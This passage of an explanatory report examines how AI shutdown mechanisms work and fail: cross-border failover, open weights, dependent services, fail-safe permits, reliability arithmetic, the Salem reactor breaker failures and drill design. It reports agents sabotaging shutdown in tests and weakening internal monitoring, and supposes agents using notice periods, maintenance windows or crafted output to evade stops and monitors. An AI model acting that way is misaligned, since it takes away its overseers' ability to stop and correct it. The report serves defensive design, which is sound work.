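The last sentence guards against impostors like the stranger in Perez's example, who took over an agent by changing a display name. The separate route is needed because the people handling the emergency might otherwise send their messages through Cloud A while trying to shut part of it down.

Sobel's clause has similar requirements for data centres that train or run AI. Operators would need shutdown equipment and secure communication channels for the minister, and would have to hold regular emergency exercises. A court could also order compensation, which might make a data-centre owner less reluctant to comply.

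The deployer, in this example the company, must be able to cut the agents off from other systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in guidance reported by Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the link between agents and the machines running their models. Ending the agents' processes may not be enough.

If the deployer is a separate business, it can ask for this in its contract with the AI vendor. Bhargava says some businesses already do. Large companies do not always know when a vendor has turned on an AI function, and a deployer can't use its right to stop an agent it doesn't know about, so the contract should also require the vendor to tell the deployer when it turns one on.

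### When the service moves to another country

Failover automatically moves a service from a failed site to a working one. Monitoring software sends regular test requests to each site and directs users elsewhere if a site stops responding. It does this even when operators have shut the site down deliberately, because it cannot distinguish a shutdown from a fire. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) lists such backup systems among the reasons that AI is hard to shut down.

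Suppose Cloud A is in London and Cloud B is in Dublin. A British minister orders the London data centre to shut down, which stops the model servers and the 600 agents there. If the company has configured its software to restart the agents in Cloud B, all 1,000 could be working again within minutes. The London data centre's other customers would still be offline.

British politicians have been debating whether ministers should have the power to order AI shutdowns. In a debate on 2 June 2026, Labour MP Sobel complained that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His clause would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, if an AI system had compromised other computer systems and posed a catastrophic risk.

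The clause covers data centres more thoroughly than services. A data centre could not reopen until its operator had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. But the clause does not cover restarting the same model in another data centre, so in the example the company could run it in Dublin while London was still under review.

Sobel told the House of Commons on 16 June that compliance would cost little, because only a handful of data centres would need new equipment and some already had it (Hansard, 2026). He may be right about the equipment, but the larger loss would be the interrupted work of other customers in the building. He did not push the clause to a vote. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September, and the government rejected them. It argued that blocking access within Britain would not stop people from building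 or misusing models elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot.

The government is right about models running abroad, but its argument does not address Sobel's concern about an attack launched from machines in Britain. Stopping those machines could interrupt the attack, and if the system moved to Dublin, Irish officials could take over the effort to stop it.

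Ministers preferred to place the shutdown point with the organisations that use AI. The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the bill under debate could already require a regulated organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Later government amendments, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let ministers order providers of essential services to disable a supplier's product, whatever country the supplier was in, if it threatened national security.

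Failover cannot defeat this approach. A hospital that has stopped using a model is safe from its output whether the model runs in London or Dublin. But the model is still available to everyone else, including anyone using it to attack the hospital.

The location of the user's own servers can also be a poor guide to where the model runs. The TechRadar article describes a European company that moves its AI application to a data centre in Frankfurt but still calls a model hosted elsewhere. Shutting down the Frankfurt data centre would stop the application but leave the model running.

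Banning failover would be a mistake, because it keeps services running through ordinary faults and attacks. An opposition speaker in the June debate mentioned the apparent Iranian targeting of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and argued that essential work must be able to continue during an attack. A better solution is for the stop to follow the service:

> *Failover.* A stop applies to the service at every site and in every country, including standby sites. Before starting the model, each site must check that no stop is in force.

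In the two-cloud example, the engineer should first disable the automatic transfer between clouds and then set the number of model servers to zero in both. If she reverses the order, the software may start moving work while she is still stopping it.

A British order may have no legal force over an operator in Dublin, but the company's contract with that operator can require it to act wherever the emergency began. This is a good reason to write cloud operators' duties into contracts as well as legislation.

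### Copies that the developer cannot reach

The business customer in the example runs the model on machines in its own building, so none of the company's controls affect that copy. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a British legal article, explains that a remote switch for such a system works only if the system is connected and the user does not tamper with the switch. An honest customer might accept a remote switch, but anyone who has the weights can load them into different software that lacks it.

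The customer therefore has to operate the first shutdown point for its own copy. The licence, or a law, could require this:

> *Hosted copies.* Anyone who runs a licensed copy must be able to stop it, and every agent that uses it, within one hour of a notice from the developer or the state. The host must keep a contact available at all hours, confirm the stop in writing and take part in one drill a year.

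This clause would close the gap in SB 1047, which required neither the developer nor the customer to stop such a copy. The customer gets an hour, rather than the ten minutes allowed for the company's own service, because it may have only a small technical team. If the customer's agents could do serious harm in less than an hour, the customer should not have a licence on these terms.

Contracts and shutdown notices will not stop someone who has stolen the weights. A law can require cloud operators to shut down any stolen copy they learn of, but they need a way to recognise it. They could compare stored files with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the original weights. This would identify an exact copy, but changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, and encrypting the file also prevents a match. Legal requirements are more useful for making the developer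 protect the weights before a theft and report what was stolen immediately afterwards.

Open weights are model weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. The developer can withdraw the official download, and a government can tell large cloud operators to stop serving the model, but neither step affects copies on other machines. *Technical Requirements* concludes that once powerful weights are public, preventing their use becomes "very challenging". Its proposals include restricting the release of models with high-risk capabilities and not training such models at all.

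A requirement on hosts can still stop many copies. If 9,000 of an open model's 10,000 running copies are on three large clouds, a shutdown order to those clouds reaches 90 percent of the copies. That removes about 90 percent of the problem when the danger is a fault that makes the model's agents repeat orders. It may remove almost none of the danger from a criminal group using the model for hacking, because the group will have chosen to run its copy somewhere else.

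Large models need expensive hardware, which limits where people can hide them. This protection weakens as developers find ways to run capable models on cheaper machines. *Technical Requirements* aims to exempt consumer computers from monitoring, unless dangerous models have already spread to them.

A rule should define its scope by the hosts it covers, for example "every copy on the machines of listed cloud operators and licensed customers", because a requirement to stop "all copies" of an open model would be impossible to meet. A developer might respond to such a requirement by ignoring it, or by not publishing any weights, including those of harmless models.

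### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown can harm people who had nothing to do with the emergency. Cyberattacks on British public services were not AI shutdowns, but they give an idea of the scale. Sobel told fellow MPs that the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and directly cost at least £32.7 million. Another MP described a 2020 attack on Redcar and Cleveland council that left about 135,000 residents without online public services.

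The effect is worse when many organisations in one sector depend on the same supplier. In the June debate, the MP Matt Western proposed limiting how many customers in a sector one technology-management company could serve, so that a single failure could not paralyse the sector. A similar limit for AI models would make shutdown easier, but it could force some hospitals to use a worse model. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same frontier models and so face more risk from a switch-off.

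Foreign control adds to the concern, because a British shutdown law cannot make an American company keep a model on. Anthropic's British customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of an American order. In a survey by Proton, reported in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 74 percent of respondents worried about losing access to services. Proton benefits from that worry because it sells alternatives to American cloud services, but the June order shows the risk is real. Services that depend on a model need a replacement for it, whoever orders the shutdown.

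One replacement is an earlier version of the model. The developer keeps it ready on spare machines and redirects essential users' requests to it when the newer version stops. The company might have to keep another 40 machines idle to continue all its work in Cloud A at full speed, but four might be enough if only a tenth of that work were essential. The company also has to test the older model on each task beforehand, because instructions written for one version may not work well with another.

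However, a trick that bypasses the new model's safeguards may also work on last year's model. Another company's model is less likely to have the same weakness, and Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises businesses to look for alternatives so that they don't depend on one provider. But if thousands of customers switch to the same alternative at once, it may not have enough capacity.

People should be able to take over the most important tasks when the model is shut down. Suppose a hospital uses the model to sort 600 test results an hour by urgency, and its staff can sort 100 an hour by hand. During a shutdown, the backlog grows by 500 an hour. If the laboratory already marks results from intensive care and the emergency department, staff can start with those and leave routine tests until the model or its replacement is available. Without such marks, an urgent result could wait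 behind thousands of routine ones. Before an emergency, the hospital needs to run an exercise to find out whether staff can pick out the urgent results without the model.

Guccione recommends that businesses list the AI models they use, the processes that depend on them and the data and systems connected to them. A rule could also require essential services to record how long each task can go without the model and what would take over. Otherwise, a utility might discover only during a shutdown that nobody remembers how to schedule repairs by hand.

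### When should a stop wait?

Advance notice gives dependent services time to switch to their replacements, but the AI keeps running in the meantime. Suppose a sudden stop would cost a hospital £300,000 and two hours' notice would cut this to £50,000. The notice is worthwhile on average only if the AI would do less than £250,000 of harm in those two hours, or about £2,080 a minute. If the thousand stock-buying agents were placing 2,000 faulty orders a minute, waiting would be the worse choice if each order did just over £1 of harm on average.

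In that case the company should stop the agents at once but keep answering the hospital's requests for two hours. Delaying the stop for one customer does far less harm than delaying it for everyone. The rule should limit this exception to services whose interruption would endanger life, and it should set a fixed end time. If every business could call itself essential, the exception would soon cover most of the model's users.

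The hospital's connection should also carry as little risk as possible. The model could sort test results but have no credentials to change records or contact other systems. The hospital could keep this limited connection if the emergency were an accident in another application, such as the faulty orders. But if the model itself seemed to be deceiving its operators, the hospital would have to switch to manual work immediately, however inconvenient, because the answers it received might be deceptive too.

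Notice can also warn an adversary. An agent with access to a company's email might read that the model will stop at three o'clock and use the time to copy files or create new keys. Public notice therefore suits planned stops and legal restrictions when no attack is under way. When responders suspect that an AI system is trying to stay running, they should stop it and then immediately tell its users. Essential services can cope with an unannounced stop only if their replacements are ready to start without notice, so a rule should require such replacements even if it also allows slower stops.

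## How does a shutdown mechanism keep working when parts fail?

A replacement service is useful only if the stop control works. Customers complain within minutes when a model server breaks, but a stop control is normally unused, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for months, until operators need it in an emergency.

The table lists seven ways a stop could fail in the two-cloud example.

| What fails | What happens | Design answer |
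|---|---|---|
| Network | The stop command never reaches Cloud B | Servers stop by themselves when they lose contact |
| Control plane | The engineer cannot set the number of servers to zero | A second route, such as the network connection or the power |
| Expired keys | The emergency password ran out last month | A warning before expiry, and drills that use the real password |
| Absent staff | The alert arrives at 3 a.m. and nobody answers | An automatic pause if nobody responds in time |
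| Silent fault | An update in March disconnected the stop control | Frequent tests and a second stop control |
| Compromised operator | A thief with an engineer's password cancels the stop | One person can order a stop, but cancelling it takes two |
| Action by the AI | An agent changes the stop control or the monitor | The AI has no access to either |

The rule for operators deliberately favours stopping. A thief with one stolen password could halt the service, but the company can undo a false stop far more easily than the damage from a disabled shutdown mechanism.

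### Running only with fresh permission

Normally, a model runs until it receives a stop command, so it keeps running if it loses its network connection. With a dead man's switch, the system runs only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. On a train, for example, the brakes come on if the driver collapses and lets go of a handle. This design is fail-safe, meaning that a fault or a lost signal leads to the safe state. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a train that breaks down and halts as having failed safely, unlike one that crashes.

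For the company's model, a dead man's switch could work like this:

1. A permission service, on machines that the agents cannot reach, checks that the monitors are working and that no stop is in force.
2. If both are true, it signs a permit that lasts five minutes and sends it to every model server. It sends a new one every few seconds.
3. A small program beside each server checks the signature and the time.
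4. When the last permit runs out, that program shuts the server down without waiting for a command.

To stop the model, the engineer tells the service to stop signing permits. If the service keeps signing them, she can switch it off, which also stops the model. Either step would also have stopped the two copies in Cloud A that the control plane could no longer reach. Petrie's chip licences work on the same principle.

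The check in step 1 is essential because a service that signed permits on a timer would keep signing them even when every monitor was down. In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The practices include shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

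The drawback of fail-safe permission is spurious trips, or unneeded shutdowns. In an invented example, the connection to the permission service fails 62 times a year. Fifty of the outages last less than a minute, eight last between one and five minutes, and four last between five minutes and an hour.

| Permit lasts | False stops a year | Most actions 1,000 agents can take after losing contact |
|---|---|---|
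| 1 minute | 12 | 2,000 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 10,000 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 120,000 |

Five minutes matches the time the earlier pause-first budget allows for a stop to reach every agent. One minute would be safer in theory, but engineers who face a false stop every month may look for ways to disable the mechanism.

A backup permission service would prevent most of the false stops, because the model could run with a permit from either service. But the engineer would then have to halt both services to stop the model, and an attacker who controlled either one could keep the model running.

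### How often will the stop fail?

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, measures reliability by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a mechanism does not work when needed. Vatn (2022) derives a simple formula for it in *TPK4120*, a set of university lecture notes.

Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous faults and T the time between tests. Right after a test, the chance of a hidden fault is close to zero. It then rises steadily and reaches about λT just before the next test. The average is half of that:

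**probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2**

Suppose a stop control develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, so λ is 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the probability that the control fails when needed is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands. With monthly tests it is about 0.004, or one in 240. The formula, λT/2, where T is the time between tests in years, is an approximation for small values of λT. The exact figure for yearly tests is 0.048.

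IEC 61508 sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, as The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) explains. Level 1 covers 0.1 down to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter. Testing monthly instead of yearly would therefore move this stop control from level 1 to level 2 without new equipment.

It is better still to detect faults automatically. The stop control could send itself a harmless message every minute and alert staff if no reply came. A fault found this way lasts about as long as the repair takes. With 0.1 faults a year and eight hours per repair, the control would be out of action for an average of 0.8 hours a year, so the probability of it being out of action at any given moment would be about 0.0001.

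The formula assumes that a test finds every hidden fault. Suppose a drill finds only 80 percent of them, because it always runs while the control plane is healthy and so never uses the emergency route. The other 20 percent remain until the company rebuilds the whole mechanism, which it does every five years.

| Drills | Faults that drills find | Faults that drills miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
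| Yearly | 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 / 2 = 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Monthly | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.053 |

Drilling twelve times as often reduces the failure rate by less than half, so a regulator should find out what a drill tests before asking for more drills.

The 61508 Association works through an industrial case with a similar result. A system that protects against dangerous pressure has three sensors, a computer and two shut-off valves. The calculated chance that the system fails when needed is about one in 777. The valves account for about four fifths of that chance and the computer for almost nothing. A more realistic allowance for faults that the sensors share raises the chance to one in 717. If tests also find only 85 percent of the valves' hidden faults, because they leave out a leak test, it rises to one in 295.

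An AI company could make the same mistake by perfecting the software that decides when to stop and neglecting the part that revokes the agents' keys.

### Two channels and the faults they share

A second stop control, or channel, helps if either one can stop the system alone. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are faulty is about (λT)²/3, where λ is each channel's failure rate and T is the time between tests. With a failure rate of 0.1 per year and yearly tests, that chance is about 0.0033, compared with 0.05 for one channel.

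Multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 gives 0.0025, which underestimates the chance that both channels are faulty if staff test them on the same day, because both are then most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before the next test. Vatn shows that testing the second channel halfway between tests of the first reduces the chance that both are faulty by 38 percent, to about 0.002, at no extra cost.

Real channels are never fully independent. Both may rely on the same login service, the same engineer or the same software update, and one fault can then disable both. This is a common-cause failure. The usual way to model it is to let β be the share of faults that hit both channels:

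**probability of failure on demand ≈ βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3**

If β is 10 percent, the first part is 0.005 and the second is 0.0027. The total is about 0.008, more than twice the figure for independent channels. Shared faults account for about two thirds of it, even though nine out of ten faults affect only one channel.

The next table compares ways of improving on this.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand |
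|---|---|
| Two channels, 10% of faults shared, yearly tests | 0.0077 |
| Add a third channel | 0.0052 |
| Reduce shared faults to 5% | 0.0055 |
| Test both channels monthly | 0.0004 |

Halving the shared faults helps almost as much as adding a third channel. Monthly tests help far more than either, but only if they also reveal the shared faults.

### Missed stops and false stops

More channels also mean more false alarms. Vatn says the two main functions of a safety system are to act when something goes wrong and not to act when nothing has. Engineers balance the two by having the channels vote. In a "one of two" arrangement, either channel can stop the system. In "two of three", any two channels have to agree to stop it.

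Suppose each channel has the same hidden faults as before, is tested yearly, and shares 10 percent of its faults with the other channels. Each channel also sends one brief false stop signal a year, and 10 percent of those signals come from a cause that affects every channel at once.

| Arrangement | Missed stops per 1,000 demands | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 50 | 1 |
| One of two | 8 | 1.9 |
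| Two of two | 95 | 0.1 |
| Two of three | 13 | 0.1 |

A two-of-two design, which stops the system only when both channels signal a stop, gives the worst protection because a fault in either channel blocks the stop. A two-of-three design, which needs signals from any two of its three channels, is a good compromise and adds only one channel.

With one real emergency a year, it is a better choice than one of two unless a missed stop does more than about 330 times as much harm as a false one. This is because one of two misses about five fewer stops per 1,000 emergencies but causes 1.8 more false stops every year.

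In the earlier example, a false pause delayed 44,000 actions, and a harmful action was ten times as bad as a delayed one. On those figures, a missed stop is 330 times as bad as a false pause if it lets the agents place faulty orders for another twelve hours. The company's cloud operators would step in after ten minutes, so two of three is the better choice for its automatic pause. One of two would be better for a company with no such backup, whose agents might run unattended all weekend.

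Voting should apply only to automatic signals. One person pressing the stop button should be enough to trigger a shutdown, as ISO's emergency-stop standard already requires for machines.

### Salem: two breakers and one shared fault

Twice in four days in February 1983, the Salem Unit 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically, even though it had two channels. Electric power held its control rods out of the core, and that power passed through two breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods lost power and dropped into the core, shutting the reactor down. The design was therefore both fail-safe and one of two.

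Each breaker also had two coils that could open it. The undervoltage coil opened the breaker when the coil lost power, and the shunt coil opened it when the coil received power. The automatic protection system used only the undervoltage coil, while the operators' manual control used both.

*LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the two events. On 22 February, during start-up at 20 percent power, the water in the steam generators ran low and the protection system sent the shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, and investigators did not notice that the automatic system had failed. On 25 February, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again, and 25 seconds passed before the operators acted. A review after this second event found that both breakers had failed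 on both days.

The cause was a sticking latch in each breaker's undervoltage mechanism. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the sticking to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The undervoltage coil was fail-safe, since losing power should have opened the breaker. But fail-safe design protects against a lost signal, and here the signal arrived but the latch was stuck.

There had been several warnings. The same mechanism had stuck in a test at another plant in 1973, and Westinghouse, the manufacturer, had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) lists five plants, including Salem, where a single breaker had failed. In January 1983, one breaker stuck at Salem's second reactor because of dirt or corrosion, according to NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*. The other breaker opened and shut down the reactor, so the failure did no harm, but it should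 have raised doubts about every other breaker of that type. An AI company that finds one of its stop channels broken should likewise test the others the same day.

The NRC's analysis shows how much a shared fault matters. The NRC put the chance that one breaker fails at 0.0015. If two breakers failed independently, both would fail about twice in a million demands. But the NRC assumed that when one breaker had failed, the other had a 19 percent chance of failing too, which made a double failure more than 100 times as likely, at 0.00028. It also assumed a 10 percent chance that the operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand. It estimated that, with both breakers stuck, the chance of core damage was 0.0023 per event.

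### The diversity rule that followed

The bulletin told plants with these breakers to test the undervoltage coil separately from the shunt coil within 24 hours, or at the next shutdown if they could not test while running. A test that used both coils at once could have passed even if the undervoltage mechanism was stuck. Salem's owner proposed repeating the separate test every 31 days (Houston, *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*). The NRC later required Westinghouse reactors to send the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well.

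The NRC also completed a wider rule that it had been considering for years. In *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*, Minogue (1983) argued for the rule because existing shutdown systems could cope with several random, independent faults but were vulnerable to faults with a common cause, and each reactor needed its system about ten times a year. The NRC's staff estimated that the changes would cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant.

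The rule, adopted in 1984, requires diversity, which means building two channels differently so that one fault is unlikely to disable both. Under the current text, eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must have a second shutdown system that differs from the first all the way from the sensor's output to the point where the rods lose power. The staff wanted to extend this requirement to Westinghouse reactors such as Salem's, but the text still requires only that they have separate equipment to start the backup water supply and stop the turbine.

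A different shutdown mechanism can help even when maintenance is bad. At Salem, the operators shut the reactor down through a second coil in the same poorly maintained breakers. But diversity has limits. According to NRC meeting notes, W. Kerr asked how a second system would fix a failure that came from poor maintenance and poor management. His objection was reasonable, because a careless team would neglect both systems.

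A later dispute concerned how different the two systems had to be. In boiling-water reactors, it was over whether both could use the same type of trip unit, a component that compares a sensor's reading with a limit. The guidance published with the rule called for different equipment "to the extent reasonable and practicable", as quoted in an NRC document on the dispute. The NRC did not settle that the trip units had to differ until 1990, according to *Implementation of Alternate Rod Injection System (ARI) Diversity Requirements* (1991). A shutdown rule for AI could avoid a six-year dispute like this one by naming the parts that the two channels may not share, such as the login service.

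### Does the arithmetic apply to software?

Vatn points out that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware faults. A latch collects dirt over time, and the failure rate λ describes how often it sticks. Software does not wear out, so a bug is there from the day of the update, and the program fails whenever conditions expose it.

Two copies of the same program have the same bugs, so β in the formula rises to 100 percent and two channels are no better than one. The Norwegian PDS method accounts for such errors by adding a fixed probability of failure that does not depend on how often staff run tests. If that figure were 0.02, two channels tested monthly would have a failure probability of about 0.0204 instead of 0.0004. More reliable hardware would then make almost no difference.

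Some failures involve no broken part. Bloomfield and Rushby note that accidents in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that each work as specified. For example, the control plane was working as specified when it replaced the model server that the engineer had stopped. The failure rate λ does not cover such cases, and a second identical control plane would also have replaced the server.

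AI monitors add another shared weakness, because whatever misleads an agent may also mislead a monitor that runs on the same model. Casper and Mindermann report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies. According to the National Law Review, the October practices include using both people and models from a different family to check the facts of an incident, which is another use of diversity.

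Failure probabilities are least useful when the AI system may try to avoid being stopped. Suppose the stop control is offline for maintenance for 15 minutes a week. A random emergency has about a one in 670 chance of falling in that window, but an agent that can read the maintenance calendar can act during that window every time.

An AI agent might sabotage its shutdown mechanism simply to finish its task. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* mentions evidence, cited in a UC Berkeley risk-management guide, that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. That figure comes from one set of test conditions and is not a failure rate for commercial systems. It shows that the chance of failure can depend far more on what the AI can access than on how often staff test the equipment. Adding shutdown channels does not help if the agent can access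 all of them.

The formulas are still worth using for servers, network links and switches, where they give the lowest failure rate a company can hope for. A rule could set a numerical limit for those parts and use design requirements to deal with bugs and hostile behaviour.

### Keeping the AI away from the stop

The earlier independence clause keeps the AI away from anything that could delay, alter or cancel a stop. Meeting it takes four kinds of separation.

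The passwords and keys for the shutdown mechanism should come from a login service that the developer doesn't use for everyday work. That way, an agent that steals an administrator's cloud password can't use it to control the shutdown mechanism.

**Hardware.** The permission service and the stop control should run on their own machines, which never run agents' jobs. In the two-cloud example, these machines could be in the company's office or with a third provider. An agent that broke out of its test environment in Cloud A would then still not be on the machines that run the permission service and the stop control.

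The people who run the AI service should be able to order a stop but not to change or disable the shutdown mechanism, which a separate team should maintain. This separation limits the damage if a thief steals an operator's password or an agent deceives the operator.

The AI must not be able to change the stop program, its settings, the monitors or the logs, even while helping engineers with their work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring during ordinary coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. A person should therefore write or approve every change to the stop path. The AI also should not be able to read the maintenance calendar.

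The monitor needs one remaining connection to the agents so that it can see what they do. The October practices advise companies to assume that agents' output may contain attacks on the monitor. For example, an agent could write text that causes a monitoring model to miss a problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding AI with simpler, conventionally engineered systems that people can fully understand. For the stock-buying agents, a plain counter could stop everything if the agents together took more than 3,000 actions a minute. The counter does not read text, so nothing written can change what it does. But it would miss a single disastrous order. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards need AI to interpret their inputs, and suggest guarding those with simpler systems. The company could use an AI monitor to judge the orders and the counter as a backstop.

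A company that separates its stop control needs more staff and machines, and repairs take longer because fewer people have access. Separation also makes two of the seven failures more likely. An emergency password can expire without anyone noticing because engineers don't use it every day, and a fault can remain undetected for longer in a control that few people look at. The company therefore has to test the control more often. A small company could save some of the cost by having its cloud operator run the second channel.

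Alongside the independence clause, the sample rule could include this one, again with placeholder numbers:

> *Reliability.* At least two channels must each be able to stop everything in scope. They may not share a login service, machine, administrator or stop program. Agents must stop if they lose contact with the permission service for five minutes, or if their monitor is down for that long. The developer must test each channel separately every month. If one channel fails, the developer must test the others within 24 hours.

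The two-cloud company could meet this clause by using its permission service as one channel and the cloud operators' controls as the other, but both would depend on the company's list of jobs. If someone started an agent without the permit-checking program and left it off the list, the agent would keep running even if both channels worked.

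## How can anyone check that a shutdown mechanism works?

A tester could find that unlisted agent by stopping everything on the company's list and then asking suppliers which agents are still placing orders, but not by reading the list alone. Each kind of check misses some faults, so a company that relies on the cheapest ones may have a broken stop control for years without knowing.

### Seven kinds of evidence

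| Evidence | What the checker does | A fault it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Reads diagrams, settings and lists of permissions | Two channels that share a login service | A server that differs from the diagram |
| Component test | Revokes one test agent's key and times the result | A key that still works after revocation | Faults in how the parts work together |
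| Partial live test | Stops some servers or agents in the real service | A control plane that starts replacements | Limits that appear only at full scale |
| Full live drill | Stops the whole service on a date staff know | An agent missing from the list | Slow decisions, because staff are ready |
| Unannounced drill | Does the same without warning staff | An alert that nobody answers at 3 a.m. | An opponent who resists the stop |
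| Adversarial test | Has attackers try to keep the agents running | A way around the stop control | Routes the attackers did not think of |
| Record of a real shutdown | Reconstructs what happened in an emergency | Confusion about who may give the order | Whatever nobody recorded |

A design review is the cheapest of these, and it can find a shared weakness before it causes a failure. A drill would reveal that both channels use one login service only if that service happened to be down at the time. But a review of Knight Capital's installation plan could not have found the fault, because it was on the one server where technicians had not followed the plan. The company in the two-cloud example needs both a design review and a drill.

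NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to run adversarial tests on their own controls before using them, with both people and AI systems as attackers. An AI attacker can try many more routes than a person, but the guidance limits AI attackers to cases where they could not harm critical systems even if they went beyond their task. The two-cloud company should therefore let people attack the live service and let AI attack only an isolated copy.

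### What companies have published

None of the laws, company statements or assessments described in earlier sections includes the result of a live shutdown drill at an AI company. Companies may run such drills and keep the results private.

The most detailed public record is OpenAI's timeline of a real emergency, the July 2026 incident. Anthropic's response to the June order shows that the company could quickly close the access interface to two models, but not how long it would take to stop their training or the agents that use them.

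Other evidence is weaker. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, which promotes safety practices for advanced AI, found that five leading developers had published little about how they would contain a model that resists human control. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) notes that Guidelight graded only public material and so measured what developers disclosed, not whether they could contain such a model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had asked developers directly, and one answered that it had several mechanisms for rapid containment. That developer had not published a formal plan, so outsiders could not check its answer.

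Governments have also run exercises. According to SecurityWeek, more than 50 AI experts from US agencies and industry met at a Microsoft building in Virginia to practise responding to an AI incident. The exercise's main aims included sharing information and assessing response procedures. An exercise like this can show that staff don't know whom to call, but checking whether a server stops on command requires a test on real equipment.

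### Testing a live service without closing it

A company that has to shut down its whole service for every test will not test often. It can instead test by stopping one region or a few replicas, or by using a separate copy of the service.

In a regional test, the tester stops Cloud A and leaves Cloud B running. Customers notice little because their requests move to Cloud B, but the tester has to allow the same transfer that made the engineer's stop in Cloud A fail. One solution is to give 20 agents their own small group of model servers in both clouds, then stop that group in both at once. If any of the 20 agents keeps working, it has found another route to a model.

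Stopping two of Cloud A's 50 model servers is a small enough test to run every day. It shows whether those servers stop on command and whether the control plane replaces them, but not how long a full stop would take. Suppose the login service can revoke one key a second. Revoking 20 keys would take 20 seconds, but revoking 1,000 would take almost 17 minutes, well over the ten-minute limit.

A shadow copy is a second version of the whole service that receives copies of real requests but sends its orders to a dummy supplier. Testers can stop it at twice the normal peak load, disable its control plane or let an AI attack it without affecting any real shop. However, the copy has its own passwords and network links, so testing it won't detect that the real service's emergency password has expired. The copy also becomes less realistic each time engineers update only the real service.

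These methods reduce the number of full drills a company needs, but some faults appear only when everything stops. Two one-hour drills a year would interrupt the stock-buying agents for about 0.02 percent of the year, which most shops could accept. A hospital would find the interruption harder to accept and would have to practise with its replacement service first.

### How many successful tests are enough?

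Suppose a stop fails with probability *p* each time, and the tests are independent. The chance that *n* tests in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95 percent upper limit on *p* by asking which value would make that chance only 5 percent:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. If the true failure probability were above the limit, an unbroken run of *n* successes would happen less than one time in 20. The limit is not an estimate of how often the stop fails, because a perfect mechanism and a mediocre one have the same limit if each has passed all 12 of its tests.

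| Successes in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure probability | Time needed at one test a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 2 months |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 29 | Just under 10% | About 2½ years |
| 299 | Just under 1% | About 25 years |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | About 250 years |

The earlier sample rule requires two unannounced drills a year. After five years without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability would still be 26 percent. The formula for two channels with monthly tests gave a failure probability of 0.0004, and confirming that figure by testing alone would take about 7,500 tests without a failure. No company could run enough full drills to prove that its stop is highly reliable, so the main reason to run them is to find faults.

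Engineers can run automated component tests many more times. A program that revokes a test agent's key every hour can complete 2,995 tests in about four months. But the count should restart whenever engineers change the software, because the earlier tests were of a different program. With weekly updates, each version gets 168 tests, which gives a limit of about 1.8 percent.

The company also has to count failed tests. If one test fails, it needs 473 tests in total instead of 299 to show that the probability of failure is below 1 percent. It cannot repair the fault, drop the failed test from its records and still count the earlier successes.

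### Why easy tests are weak evidence about a hard case

The formula assumes that the tests resemble the emergencies. Suppose both control planes are working in 80 percent of emergencies, and the stop always succeeds in those emergencies. In the other 20 percent, one control plane is down and the stop fails 40 percent of the time. The overall failure probability is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent.

If the company runs all 299 drills on quiet mornings with both control planes working, every drill will succeed. The company could report a failure probability below 1 percent when the real figure is at least 8 percent. If the tester had chosen conditions at random, in the proportions in which they occur in real emergencies, about 24 of the drills would have failed.

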